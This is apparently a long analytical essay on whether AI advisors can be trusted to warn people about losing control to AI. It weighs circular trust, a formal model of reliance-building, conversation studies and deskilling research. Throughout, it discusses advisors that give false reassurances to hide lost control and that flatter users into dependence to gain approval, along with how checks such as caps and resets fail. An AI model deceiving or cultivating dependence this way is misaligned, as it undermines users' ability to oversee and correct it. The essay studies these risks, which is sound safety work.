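The owner can also learn a little from the advisor's reports alone. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if people's vision failed at random, they would notice because they would form masses of inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, an owner who asks the same question in ten different ways may catch an advisor that guesses. Consistency is much weaker evidence against a steady bias, since an advisor that always overstated her control by the same amount would also give consistent answers. Yet the main fear about advisors is systematic error, caused for example by a developer's influence or the system's deliberate deception.

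### Alston and the case of perception

People's trust in their own senses is circular too. Alston imagines that someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check the report, he can look for himself, but then he relies on perception to test perception. He could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photograph or read the instrument that analyzes it. Even an ecological theory that predicts where goldfinches will be rests on earlier observations.

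He calls a source "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. Perception, memory and reasoning are probably basic. Suppose someone checks a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% were true and concludes that perception is reliable. This argument is epistemically circular because the person has to trust perception in practice to accept the premises, even though the conclusion isn't one of them.

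Alston holds that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If people's senses are reliable and they have no special reason to doubt them, their perceptual beliefs may be justified even though they have never proved that perception is reliable. They can then use those beliefs to support the claim that perception is reliable. Alston distinguishes between being justified, a state one can be in without arguing for anything, and justifying a belief by argument. If people had to justify every premise by argument before using it, nobody could justify anything.

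This suggests that even a circular record could give the owner justified trust in a reliable advisor. But Alston adds that a circular argument cannot rationally convince someone who really doubts the source, because that person will doubt the premises too. Once someone has reason to think a source unreliable, its own reports cannot restore her confidence. Most people don't seriously doubt their eyes, but the owner began asking about A because she doubted it.

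In later work Alston was blunter about how little such arguments offer. A crystal-ball gazer is just as entitled to say that if crystal balls are reliable, their record shows it. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell good sources from bad ones, and an argument that can be made equally well for both doesn't help them.

Alston also warns against asking too much. In his account, a person who wants "full reflective assurance" demands an argument for every premise, including the premises of each new argument. Whatever belief he starts with, he will end in an infinite series or a logical circle. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope. People can tie down any particular belief as securely as they like, but they cannot also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that one. A critic who rejected AI advisors because nobody can provide full reflective assurance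 would have to reject thermometers too. A more modest and sensible demand is that the reasons for trusting an advisor rest on something other than the advisor.

### Where the series could stop

In Alston's terms, premise 2 comes close to claiming that AI advice would be a basic source on the question of human control. If so, people might simply trust it, as they trust perception. The philosopher Crispin Wright holds that people have a kind of unearned entitlement to take certain things for granted, because otherwise they could not inquire into anything. He develops an idea from Wittgenstein, who compared such assumptions to the hinges that must stay put for a door to turn. Alston once defended trust in firmly established ways of forming beliefs on similar grounds, arguing that people could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all, and would have no better argument for any replacement.

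An AI advisor is not a hinge of this sort today, since people formed beliefs about power for thousands of years without one. It could become something like one if ministries, courts and newspapers all came to depend on AI analysis, because a society might then find it extremely difficult to inquire into anything without it. Alston's practical defence would start to apply, but dependence would not make the advice more accurate. Critics say this defence shows only that trust is practical, which a sceptic can accept. If the owner could no longer do without the advisor, that would be a reason for concern.

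The series could also stop at something other than AI, such as a count of the cash in the safe, a court order that somebody obeys or disobeys, or a test whose answers people worked out themselves. Any of these may be fallible, but the owner can rely on them as she relies on her eyes. If one of them is relevant to her question and is strong enough evidence, premise 2 is false and the regress ends harmlessly. The other premises can be disputed too.

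### Whether people would have only the advisor's word

Premise 1 is too strong. People who are losing influence have evidence of it that doesn't come from AI, including wages, elections and seeing their own orders ignored. A critic can make the weaker claim that this evidence may arrive too late, or be too ambiguous to settle the question without AI. For example, an owner whose instructions are ignored will eventually notice, but perhaps only after a change to the voting rules has made those instructions worthless.

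Defenders of the proposal may not gain much by rejecting the premise outright. The more easily people can notice the loss for themselves, the less they need advisors to warn them. AI advice would then be a useful supplement, but it was supposed to help with the cases that people would miss.

The best position for a defender is in between. The advisor might give early, specific warnings that people could later check against their own observations, so that even weak evidence would be enough to test a strong forecast. Suppose it predicts that within six months the board will lose its power to replace the managing system. The owner may be unable to forecast this herself, but in six months she can try to replace the system, though by then it may be too late for the answer to help her.

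### When checking is easier than producing

Premise 2 is open to the objection that people can often check an answer they could never have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in under a minute, whether or not the person who supplied it is honest. Similarly, a mathematician can use a simple program to check each step of a formal proof that a much cleverer system discovered.

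Parts of an advisor's answer may be checkable without any judgement by an AI. *stop asking large language models to verify large language* points out that ordinary software can check whether a cited document exists, when it appeared and whether somebody has altered it. In the author's early experiments, simple rules rejected some fabricated citations but could not reliably detect every misleading source. An advisor could quote only genuine documents and still mislead people by leaving others out.

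The objection works better for warnings than for reassurances. If an advisor warns the owner that clause 14 of a contract lets the managing system appoint its own auditors, she can read clause 14. She may need a lawyer to explain it, but she doesn't need another AI. If the advisor says that no contract, software update or informal practice threatens her control, there is no specific text for her to check. To confirm this, she would have to search everything the advisor searched, which is the work she delegated to it. An advisor hiding a loss of control would also be more likely to give a false reassurance than a false warning.

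Developers could try to close this gap by training advisors on questions with checkable answers and hoping that the same care and honesty carry over to the rest. Davidson's argument about truthfulness includes a similar hope. The checkable questions provide real evidence, so the argument is not merely circular. But the inference from those questions to the rest needs support, and if that support consists of the advisor's own account of how it reasons, the owner is reasoning as Roxanne did. Premise 2 is therefore false of many claims an advisor might make. It is most plausible for a broad reassurance about a situation nobody has been in before.

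### Whether revocable reliance is delegation

One objection to premise 3 is that a person who chooses her advisor, sets the terms and can stop at any time is still exercising judgement, though about whom to ask rather than about the question itself.

Lange defends an arrangement of this kind. His account treats an AI's output as one reason among others and includes checkpoints at which users reconsider. He argues that users then keep ultimate responsibility for their beliefs and are ready to step in when evidence emerges that the AI is mistaken or working outside its domain. People who spot such evidence contribute something useful, which he presents as a reason to keep people in control that doesn't depend on any moral or political view.

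This is a good answer where evidence does emerge. The owner could schedule a checkpoint every quarter, but a checkpoint doesn't itself supply evidence. If she has only the advisor's reports to review, she will approve the arrangement each time, whether or not she should. So premise 3 fails where the advisor is one of several sources, but holds where premises 1 and 2 are both true.

A person's ability to stop relying on the advisor may also weaken. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who is "always free to ignore" an AI's advice but comes to follow more of it as she uses it. Premise 3 doesn't depend on this, because even a person who could easily stop has delegated the judgement while she lets the advisor settle it.

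Delegating a judgement is also different from delegating a decision. An owner who learns from her advisor that she is losing control can still decide what to do about it, including nothing. She has given up less than critics sometimes suggest, but the judgement she has delegated is unusually important because it determines whether she tries to take back anything else she has handed over. If she believes a false reassurance about her own control, she loses her reason to look for the mistake, whereas a household that wrongly trusts its thermostat will notice the cold.

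### The objection that the argument proves too much

Patients trust doctors whose advice they cannot check, and almost everyone who believes in relativity relies on physicists in the same way. Hardwig held that such trust is often more rational than thinking for oneself. People would have more reason to reject an argument that treats all such trust as surrender than to stop trusting their doctors.

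The usual reply is that people have other grounds for trusting human experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) says that patients legitimately trust clinicians because of their training, experience and knowledge. It says that tools such as calculators have no expertise or responsibility of their own, but that people can reasonably rely on a tool for a task if they understand well enough what it can and cannot do. For example, a researcher may have a chatbot summarise articles she has already selected, provided she realises that it doesn't verify their claims or find the articles she missed. An AI advisor's forecast of lost human control fits neither case well, because the advisor has no professional career to lose and nobody yet understands the limits of such forecasts.

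That reply is incomplete, because a patient learns about her doctor's training from other people, and about those people from still more people. Reid counted testimony among the basic sources of belief, alongside perception and memory. If our trust in human testimony is circular as a whole and we accept it anyway, a defender of AI advisors can ask why AI testimony should be different.

Human testimony is different because it comes alongside a great deal of other evidence and from people with different interests. A patient can see whether her neighbour recovered, and a surgeon's rival has a motive to expose him. A thousand doctors can all be wrong, as they once were about bloodletting, but it would be hard for them to deceive everybody on purpose. So Premise 2, adapted to human experts, is false in most cases. It would also be false of AI advisors if many rival systems made different mistakes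 and people could see how their advice turned out.

The adapted premises are true of some human experts. A ruler may learn about plots only from the chief of his secret police, who also chooses the people who investigate the secret police. The argument correctly implies that this ruler has delegated the judgement of whether he is safe from his own police. This suggests that the argument counts against the right arrangements, and that its critics are mistaken to read it as a general attack on trust. Since the case doesn't involve computers, it is also a reason not to use the argument as a general attack on AI.

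### If the advisor is in fact reliable

Some philosophers would reject the demand for a check. Externalists hold that whether a person knows something can depend on facts she is unaware of, such as whether her source is reliable. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic* gives a basic version of this view for justification, on which a belief is justified if and only if it results from a highly reliable process and the believer has no defeaters (reasons to give the belief up). On this view, if the owner's advisor is reliable and she has no reason to doubt it, she may know that she is still in control without needing a second advisor, so the regress never begins.

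Externalists can say this without accepting Roxanne's reasoning, though Vogel used her case against them. They can also point out that small children know where their toys are without having a theory of perception. It seems plausible that people can learn from a source they have never tested, and an argument against AI advisors shouldn't depend on denying this.

But the owner may not meet the condition about defeaters. She has probably read that AI systems might lie, and her own doubts led her to ask about B and C. If those doubts are reasonable, the externalist must say that her belief is no longer justified, even if the advisor is perfectly reliable. Further assurances from the advisor can't restore her justification, because she would have to trust the advisor to accept them. On the externalist account, then, someone who never worried about advisors might know that she was in control,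 while someone who worried for good reasons would need other evidence to regain that knowledge.

Even without defeaters, externalism leaves the practical question open. Two owners might have different advisors, one reliable and one not. Each advisor tells its owner that she is still in control, and everything else looks the same to both owners. An externalist can say that only the owner with the reliable advisor knows she is in control. But neither owner can tell whether her own advisor is the reliable one, so neither can use this difference to decide whether to let the arrangement continue.

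Krueger argues that it is irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned AI without strong evidence that it is aligned. An owner who trusts an advisor without evidence that it is sound is gambling, even if it is sound. On an externalist view, she may still gain knowledge from a sound advisor, but her decision to trust it was not careful.

Gambles can be reasonable, so "irresponsible" is too strong where little is at stake. Suppose that a person gains G by relying on a sound advisor and loses L by relying on an unsound one. Roger's rough guesses about deception imply about a 72% chance that the advisor doesn't lie egregiously. If that makes it sound, relying on it pays on average when

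0.72 × G > 0.28 × L

so L must be less than about 2.6 times G. That is an acceptable bet for planning a holiday, and a poor one if L is the permanent loss of human control, unless G is enormous. If independent testing raised the chance to 99%, the bet would pay for losses up to 99 times the gain. The advisor itself would be no better than before, but it would be reasonable to rely on it for much more serious questions.

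*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that G may indeed be enormous, since it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand over control to aligned AI. In that case, refusing advice is also risky, and a person without assurance has no safe option. This strengthens Krueger's point, because better evidence about the advisor would prevent people both from trusting a misaligned advisor and from refusing an aligned one.

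### What follows from which premises

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The weakest is that, in the feared situation, people would depend on an AI's word for their belief about whether they were in control. This conclusion needs only premise 1, and it would hold even if they had excellent reasons to trust the AI. It isn't alarming on its own, because people depend on others for most of what they know.

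A stronger conclusion is that no independent warrant exists, so people would have no grounds independent of AI for trusting the answer. This conclusion needs premises 1 and 2, because people with other evidence about their situation could check the answer against it, and people who could test the advisor itself would have grounds for believing it. It does not need premise 3, because people can lack independent warrant without delegating anything. An externalist can accept this conclusion and still hold that people with a reliable advisor have knowledge. These people would still lack assurance, so they could not tell a trustworthy advisor from one that only seems trustworthy.

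The strongest conclusion is that the remedy is self-defeating, because people who ask an AI whether they have lost control lose it by doing so. This conclusion requires all three premises and the assumption that people rely on the advice. It also requires a premise missing from the numbered argument, that delegating this judgement without a check is itself a loss of control. That premise is plausible on Pettit's account of freedom, at least if some agent could exploit the arrangement, but false on Davidson's view if the advisor serves people well.

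Even with the extra premise, "defeats itself" is an exaggeration. People who had delegated the judgement might still hear a true warning, act on it and recover the power they were losing, including the power to check their advisors. A smoke alarm of unknown quality is better than none if somebody goes to look when it sounds, but it makes a household less safe if people take its silence as proof that there is no fire and stop checking for smoke themselves. Advisors could do similar harm if people treated a reassuring answer as a reason to stop collecting other evidence.

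## How reliance on an advisor grows with use

People usually stop checking an advisor gradually, without deciding to. A driver starts asking an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and checks it less and less. A year later she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route herself. She still wants to go to the same places, and she could have ignored the advice at any junction. Oberman uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of how reliance builds up over many exchanges, published in August 2026.

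The model tests boxing, an old idea in AI safety of letting an AI answer questions but not act in the world. Critics have long worried that whoever reads the answers will act on them. Oberman asks what still limits how much power a person can lose if each piece of advice can make her more likely to follow the next. Others expect reliance to grow but have not modelled it. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill predicted that people would hand over more decisions to AI advisors as they came to trust them over the years.

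### The share of behaviour that follows the advice

Oberman writes ε (epsilon) for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If ε is 0.2, she does what the advisor recommends in a fifth of rounds, and in the rest she does what she would have done anyway. At 0 she ignores the advisor, and at 1 it is in effect acting through her. Each message changes the share:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

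Here δ (delta) is the rate at which reliance fades when nothing maintains it, and η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance. A plain, correct answer might have an η of zero, while a flattering message that makes the user feel she needs the advisor has a higher one. Oberman multiplies η by 1 − ε because a message can only win over behaviour that doesn't follow the advice yet. If ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the next value is

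0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27

If every message is like this one, ε levels off at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds. If reliance never fades, ε approaches 1.

An advisor can make a user more reliant on it without changing what she does that day. For example, it may tell her "you were wise to ask me first" and then recommend exactly what she had planned. She is then more likely to follow its next recommendation.

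### Why a higher share lowers what a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee herself whatever the advisor recommends. In his simplest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without an advisor, she always chooses the hard task. If she follows advice in a share ε of rounds, an advisor that always recommends the easy task cuts her average to 1 − ε. When ε is 0.47, she can guarantee herself only 0.53 per round.

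She may do much better than that, because the advisor may recommend the hard task every time. Her guarantee is still 0.53, since she could not resist if the advice changed. Oberman takes this worst-case standard from Pettit's account of non-domination.

To show that a higher ε never improves the guarantee in more complicated situations, Oberman needs an assumption he calls Echo. The advisor must be able to recommend anything the person could have done unaided, including carrying on as she was. An advisor with more influence can then do everything that one with less influence could, because it can use the extra influence to recommend what she was about to do anyway. Without Echo the result can fail. If an advisor wants her to do the hard task but can only say "do the easy one", then the more obedient she is, the less it gets what it wants. Echo is realistic for a chatbot, which can write almost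 anything.

A second simplification, which matters more for people who want to check their advisors, is that the person in the model either obeys the advice or acts as if she had never read it. A real driver might infer from an odd recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and take a third road. Oberman shows that someone who uses advice in this way can guarantee herself at least as much as the person in his model, but he leaves open whether her guarantee always falls as ε rises. His result therefore applies more clearly to people who delegate their judgement than to people who treat advice as one reason among others, as Lange recommends.

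### When building reliance pays

The advisor in the model is rewarded only for the approval that users give it in each round, not for gaining power. It can choose between two kinds of message. The first is the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance. The second builds reliance but is slightly less useful, so it lowers immediate approval by an amount c. But users who rely on the advisor more second-guess it less and rate the same answer higher. Oberman writes α (alpha) for the extra approval per unit of reliance, so a user with reliance ε adds αε to each rating.

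Building reliance is then an investment, and whether it pays depends on how much the advisor values later approval. If approval in the next round counts γ (gamma) times as much as approval now, the investment pays in an open-ended relationship when

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

With Oberman's figures (α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading), the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An advisor with a γ of 0.95 therefore has a reason to build reliance if the relationship goes on long enough.

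Now suppose that reliance returns to zero at the end of each session. A reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 and raises ε from 0 to 0.01, so it earns an extra 0.01 in every later round, discounted by γ. A session of 15 rounds has 14 later rounds:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

That is just under the cost, so the advisor never builds reliance. With 16 rounds, the sum has one more term and comes to about 0.102, which is above the cost, so the advisor does build reliance.

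The change at round 16 is small. Only a message in the first round is worthwhile for the advisor, and it makes just 1% of the user's behaviour reliant on the advisor. The effect is larger when the relationship has no end. With the same figures, the advisor's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until ε reaches about 0.47, and then to answer as helpfully as it can. It stops there because too little independent behaviour is left to make building more reliance worthwhile. If γ is 0.99, it continues until ε is about 0.9. An advisor with the same rewards can thus be harmless in short sessions but take over most of a person's decisions in a long relationship.

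Economists have used similar equations to model addiction. In those models the addict does the planning, and people who care little about the future are the most likely to become addicted. Here the supplier does the planning instead, and the more weight it gives the future, the more dependence it creates.

### Why a check at launch misses the problem

Suppose a regulator tests an advisor on the day of its release and finds that people ignore it, so ε, the share of their behaviour that follows its advice, is 0. The regulator also requires that no single message ever shift a person's behaviour by more than the current value of ε. Every possible message meets this requirement, because a message can only affect the share of behaviour that follows advice. If ε rises to 0.5, the permitted shift also rises to 0.5.

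Oberman proves that no limit based only on the starting value of ε can rule out an almost total loss. A patient enough advisor will exceed any limit the regulator sets. Asking users whether they are satisfied wouldn't help either, since in this model their approval rises as they become more dependent.

The proof doesn't rule out every test at launch. A regulator could use Oberman's formulas to predict the drift if they knew how fast an advisor's messages build reliance, how much approval that reliance brings and how long people would keep using the advisor. But the first two are properties of a relationship between user and advisor that has barely begun at launch, and nobody has measured either for any real system.

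### What caps and resets achieve

Oberman examines two safeguards that the conversation cannot weaken. One is a cap, a fixed limit on ε. For instance, a company might require managers to decide nine cases out of ten without AI advice. In the two-task example, a cap of 0.1 would guarantee the person at least 0.9 per round while it held. The advisor would still gain by building reliance up to the cap.

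A cap protects less than its size suggests when the outcome of one round carries over to the next. If approval in the next round counts nine tenths as much as approval now, and the person's own payoffs are discounted at the same rate, Oberman's upper limit on the loss from an ε of 0.05 is half of everything the person could have obtained.

A reset returns reliance to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. This removes the advisor's incentive to build influence, because an advisor that will lose its influence after 15 rounds has no reason to sacrifice anything to gain it. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence an advisor could gain within a session if it had some other motive. With messages ten times as effective as those in the example, an advisor could control about 77% of a person's behaviour by the fifteenth round.

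Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but a developer can wipe only the advisor's memory, and the user still remembers that the advisor was right last week. Oberman allows for this by letting a trusting user start each session with high reliance, and a reset may achieve very little for such a user.

Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened. For example, a company owner might hold a controlling vote while her advisor recommends, in every round, a contract that would permanently give it away. With a cap of 0.1, she has a one in ten chance of signing each time. The chance that she still has her vote is 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. Reducing her reliance to zero after she had signed would let her think for herself again, but it would not restore her vote. For this reason, Oberman wants safeguards in place before people start using an advisor.

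Both measures also have drawbacks. A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and an advisor that forgets its user every 15 rounds is less useful to her.

### What the model leaves out

The advisor has an incentive to build reliance only because Oberman assumes that it is rewarded for approval and that reliance raises approval. If α is zero, the advisor has no reason to invest. Oberman chose his figures to illustrate the mathematics, so the number 15 is not an estimate for real chatbots. He calls the equation for ε a caricature, partly because a person may trust an advisor about tax but ignore it about marriage.

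The model also holds the person's desires fixed, so it does not cover an advisor that changes what the owner wants from her company. Oberman leaves this case to later work.

The model also assumes that skills never fade. What a person can achieve alone stays the same, although the driver in Oberman's own example can no longer find her way. This is a serious omission for anyone interested in checking. A reset might make the driver willing to choose her own route again, but it would not teach her the roads. Skills can also fade from lack of practice, even if the advisor has no incentive to weaken them, so an advisor trained by a better method than approval could have the same effect.

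Finally, the managers and officials who have to enforce the cap may rely on AI themselves, and Oberman says that his guarantees hold for one relationship, not for a whole society. They would also have to measure ε. If the owner asks her advisor how often she follows its advice, she has the same problem as the business owner whose accountant writes the audit.

### What happens in real conversations

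Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two were Kulveit's co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models screen and rate the conversations.

They looked for three dangers: that the user would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for her, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect her own values. They graded each danger from none to severe. Because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next, they mostly counted conversations that could lead to harm.

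Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

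The false beliefs usually started as a suspicion that the user brought to the AI. The AI confirmed it emphatically, and the user built on that confirmation. In the severe cases, people became convinced that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Others asked the AI exactly what to write to a partner and sent its answer. Users frequently asked the AI for its judgment and rarely disputed it.

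Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had already acted against their values, partly because the researchers identified such cases mainly by the user's expressions of regret.

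These ratings give some support to Oberman's assumption about approval, but they don't show that reliance causes approval. People who are eager to agree with an AI may both rely on it and rate it well. A further test suggests that the incentive may be weaker when chatbots are trained. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would favour. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful deference and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices barely changed how common disempowering replies were, so this model did not pass on the bias in the raw ratings, but it did not correct the problem either.

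The study cannot show whether individuals come to rely on AI more over time, because it treats each conversation separately. Experiments that bring the same people back for repeated conversations are better at measuring this. In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot or to rate such conversations.

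The AI ratings are also rough. They fell within one grade of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four grades, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match.

Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, and as a group they were more satisfied than the average user. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to check an advisor, because it means users could not tell from their own satisfaction whether the advice was true. People who sent a message written by the AI had a better chance of noticing bad advice, because some of them soon received an angry reply. A forecast about who will control a company in ten years is more like the false beliefs, since nothing that happens the next day will contradict it.

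In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependency, the user had no working support from friends, family or professionals, or had rejected it. It isn't clear whether the dependency or the lack of other support came first.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

Losing a skill does not always disempower a person. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has a satellite receiver. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on their values. Noticing when an advisor is wrong is plainly such a skill.

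The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of such software at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those performed without AI in the three months after. Once the software had arrived, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

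The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex.

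Other changes over the same period may explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls the result an early signal and lists seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objects that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

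A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

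| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant rise was among less experienced doctors while they used the software. Once the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

The Norwegian study did not exactly replicate the Polish one, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be real but disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skill because they never came to depend on the software. It didn't raise their detection rate while they had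 it, and the researchers thought that some of them might have been reluctant to use it effectively.

The trial was also too small to be conclusive. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two did about the same.

Two other studies suggest that using AI does not reduce doctors' skill. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after the software arrived and found that their unaided detection rates did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called the result reassuring, though doctors also tend to improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and reported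 that those who had trained with AI later performed better. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result.

These studies make a temporary loss of skill plausible, but they don't show that it is inevitable or permanent. A doctor who has become worse at spotting abnormalities without the software is also less able to notice what it misses, so even a temporary loss would make her a weaker check on the software while she is using it.

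The Polish result came to light only because the centres had two sources of evidence independent of the detection software: records of what doctors found without AI, and laboratory examination of the tissue they removed. An owner who relies on AI forecasts of her own position has no equivalent of a detection rate, so no record would show if her judgement got worse by a fifth, as the Polish doctors' detection did.

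### Whether judgement was declining already

All this evidence concerns people who start with sound judgement and may lose it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly assume that society's institutions serve people fairly well today. Subramanyam Sahoo, who has extended their argument, describes how people delegate to AI because they are slow, then lose their abilities for lack of practice, and can then no longer resist.

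One critic replies that this account starts too late, because people's ability to reason about public affairs was declining before they had AI to rely on. The critic sees that decline as one reason dependence will take hold so quickly. In the United States, the share of adults in the lowest levels of a national literacy assessment rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, when chatbots had only just become popular. The education researcher Thomas Kane and his colleagues found that pupils' progress had begun to slow years before the pandemic. Kane linked the slowdown to a decision to weaken test-based accountability, and compared that decision to switching off an early warning system.

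These figures show that some relevant skills can decline without AI. They don't show that people have become worse at judging advisors, which is a different skill from reading, and Kane's explanation may be wrong. The two accounts are also compatible, since poor judgement could lead people to depend on AI, which could then make their judgement worse. This would fit a pattern Sharma and colleagues found among individuals, in which users who seemed vulnerable, for instance because they were isolated or in a crisis, were more likely to have potentially harmful conversations. But a correlation within single conversations can't show which factor influences the other.

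Whether people's judgement declines before or after heavy use of advisors matters for the proposal that advisors would warn people in time. If it declines only afterwards, people could test their advisors now, while they still can, and set caps before they need them. If the decline began earlier, the people who would have to design those tests are already less capable than the proposal assumes, and in Oberman's terms ε may start well above zero. But an earlier decline also strengthens the case for using advisors, because people with worse unaided judgement have more to gain from a good advisor, even though they are less able to tell whether they have one.

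## Whether people notice that an advisor is unreliable

Someone who lacks the skill to check an answer may still be able to tell a good advisor from a bad one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could do this when two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that she is willing to rely on, so she can't side with the expert who agrees with her. Goldman thought her trust didn't have to be blind, as Hardwig had called laypeople's trust in experts, because she can have her own reasons to think that one expert knows more than the other. He suggested that she look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests, biases and track records.

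### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in judging who is reliable, because their premises are often what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice is in no position to tell whether they are true. She can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, and Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can give them too. This sign is worthless with AI, because a language model is about as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that set AI systems against elite debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI systems started replying in under a second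 and averaged 294 words. A language model can also nearly always produce another plausible answer to an objection.

Agreement among advisors adds no evidence if they are always wrong together. Goldman also proves the less obvious result that a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. Suppose he endorses 80% of the first expert's true claims and 80% of the false ones. His agreement then provides no extra evidence, even though he disagrees a fifth of the time. If he instead endorses 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, his agreement doubles the odds that a claim is true. So an owner with several AI advisors learns little from the fact that they sometimes disagree. She needs to know whether they disagree more often when one of them is wrong, and she can check that only on questions whose answers she already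 knows.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass students who have mastered what the examiners consider basic. AI systems now do very well on many exams. But there is no established knowledge about how a society permanently loses control to AI, so nobody is qualified to examine a person or an AI on the subject.

Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An owner can find out which company built her advisor, but it is much harder to find out whether training gave the system aims of its own. Goldman thought outsiders would find it especially hard to detect a bias shared by a whole field. Every company that sells AI advice gains when people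 rely on AI, so comparing different companies' advisors may not reveal a bias about whether people rely on AI too much.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of whether an expert is reliable, because a novice can later check some claims that she couldn't judge when they were made. In 2001, it took an astronomer to say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether it starts after the repair. A mechanic or doctor who repeatedly picks the right remedy out of thousands is unlikely to be just lucky.

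AI advisors can build good track records on code because people can check whether it runs. But a forecast about who will hold power in ten years takes ten years to check, and the system that made it may no longer be available by then. For example, researchers running four experiments on AI advice had to change models before the last experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the one they were using.

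### Advisors that are always right or always wrong

Those experiments come from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 puzzles, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Each had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence in the one they chose. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level in a swimming pool if someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the water. (It falls, though only 19% of students in a trial run got this right.)

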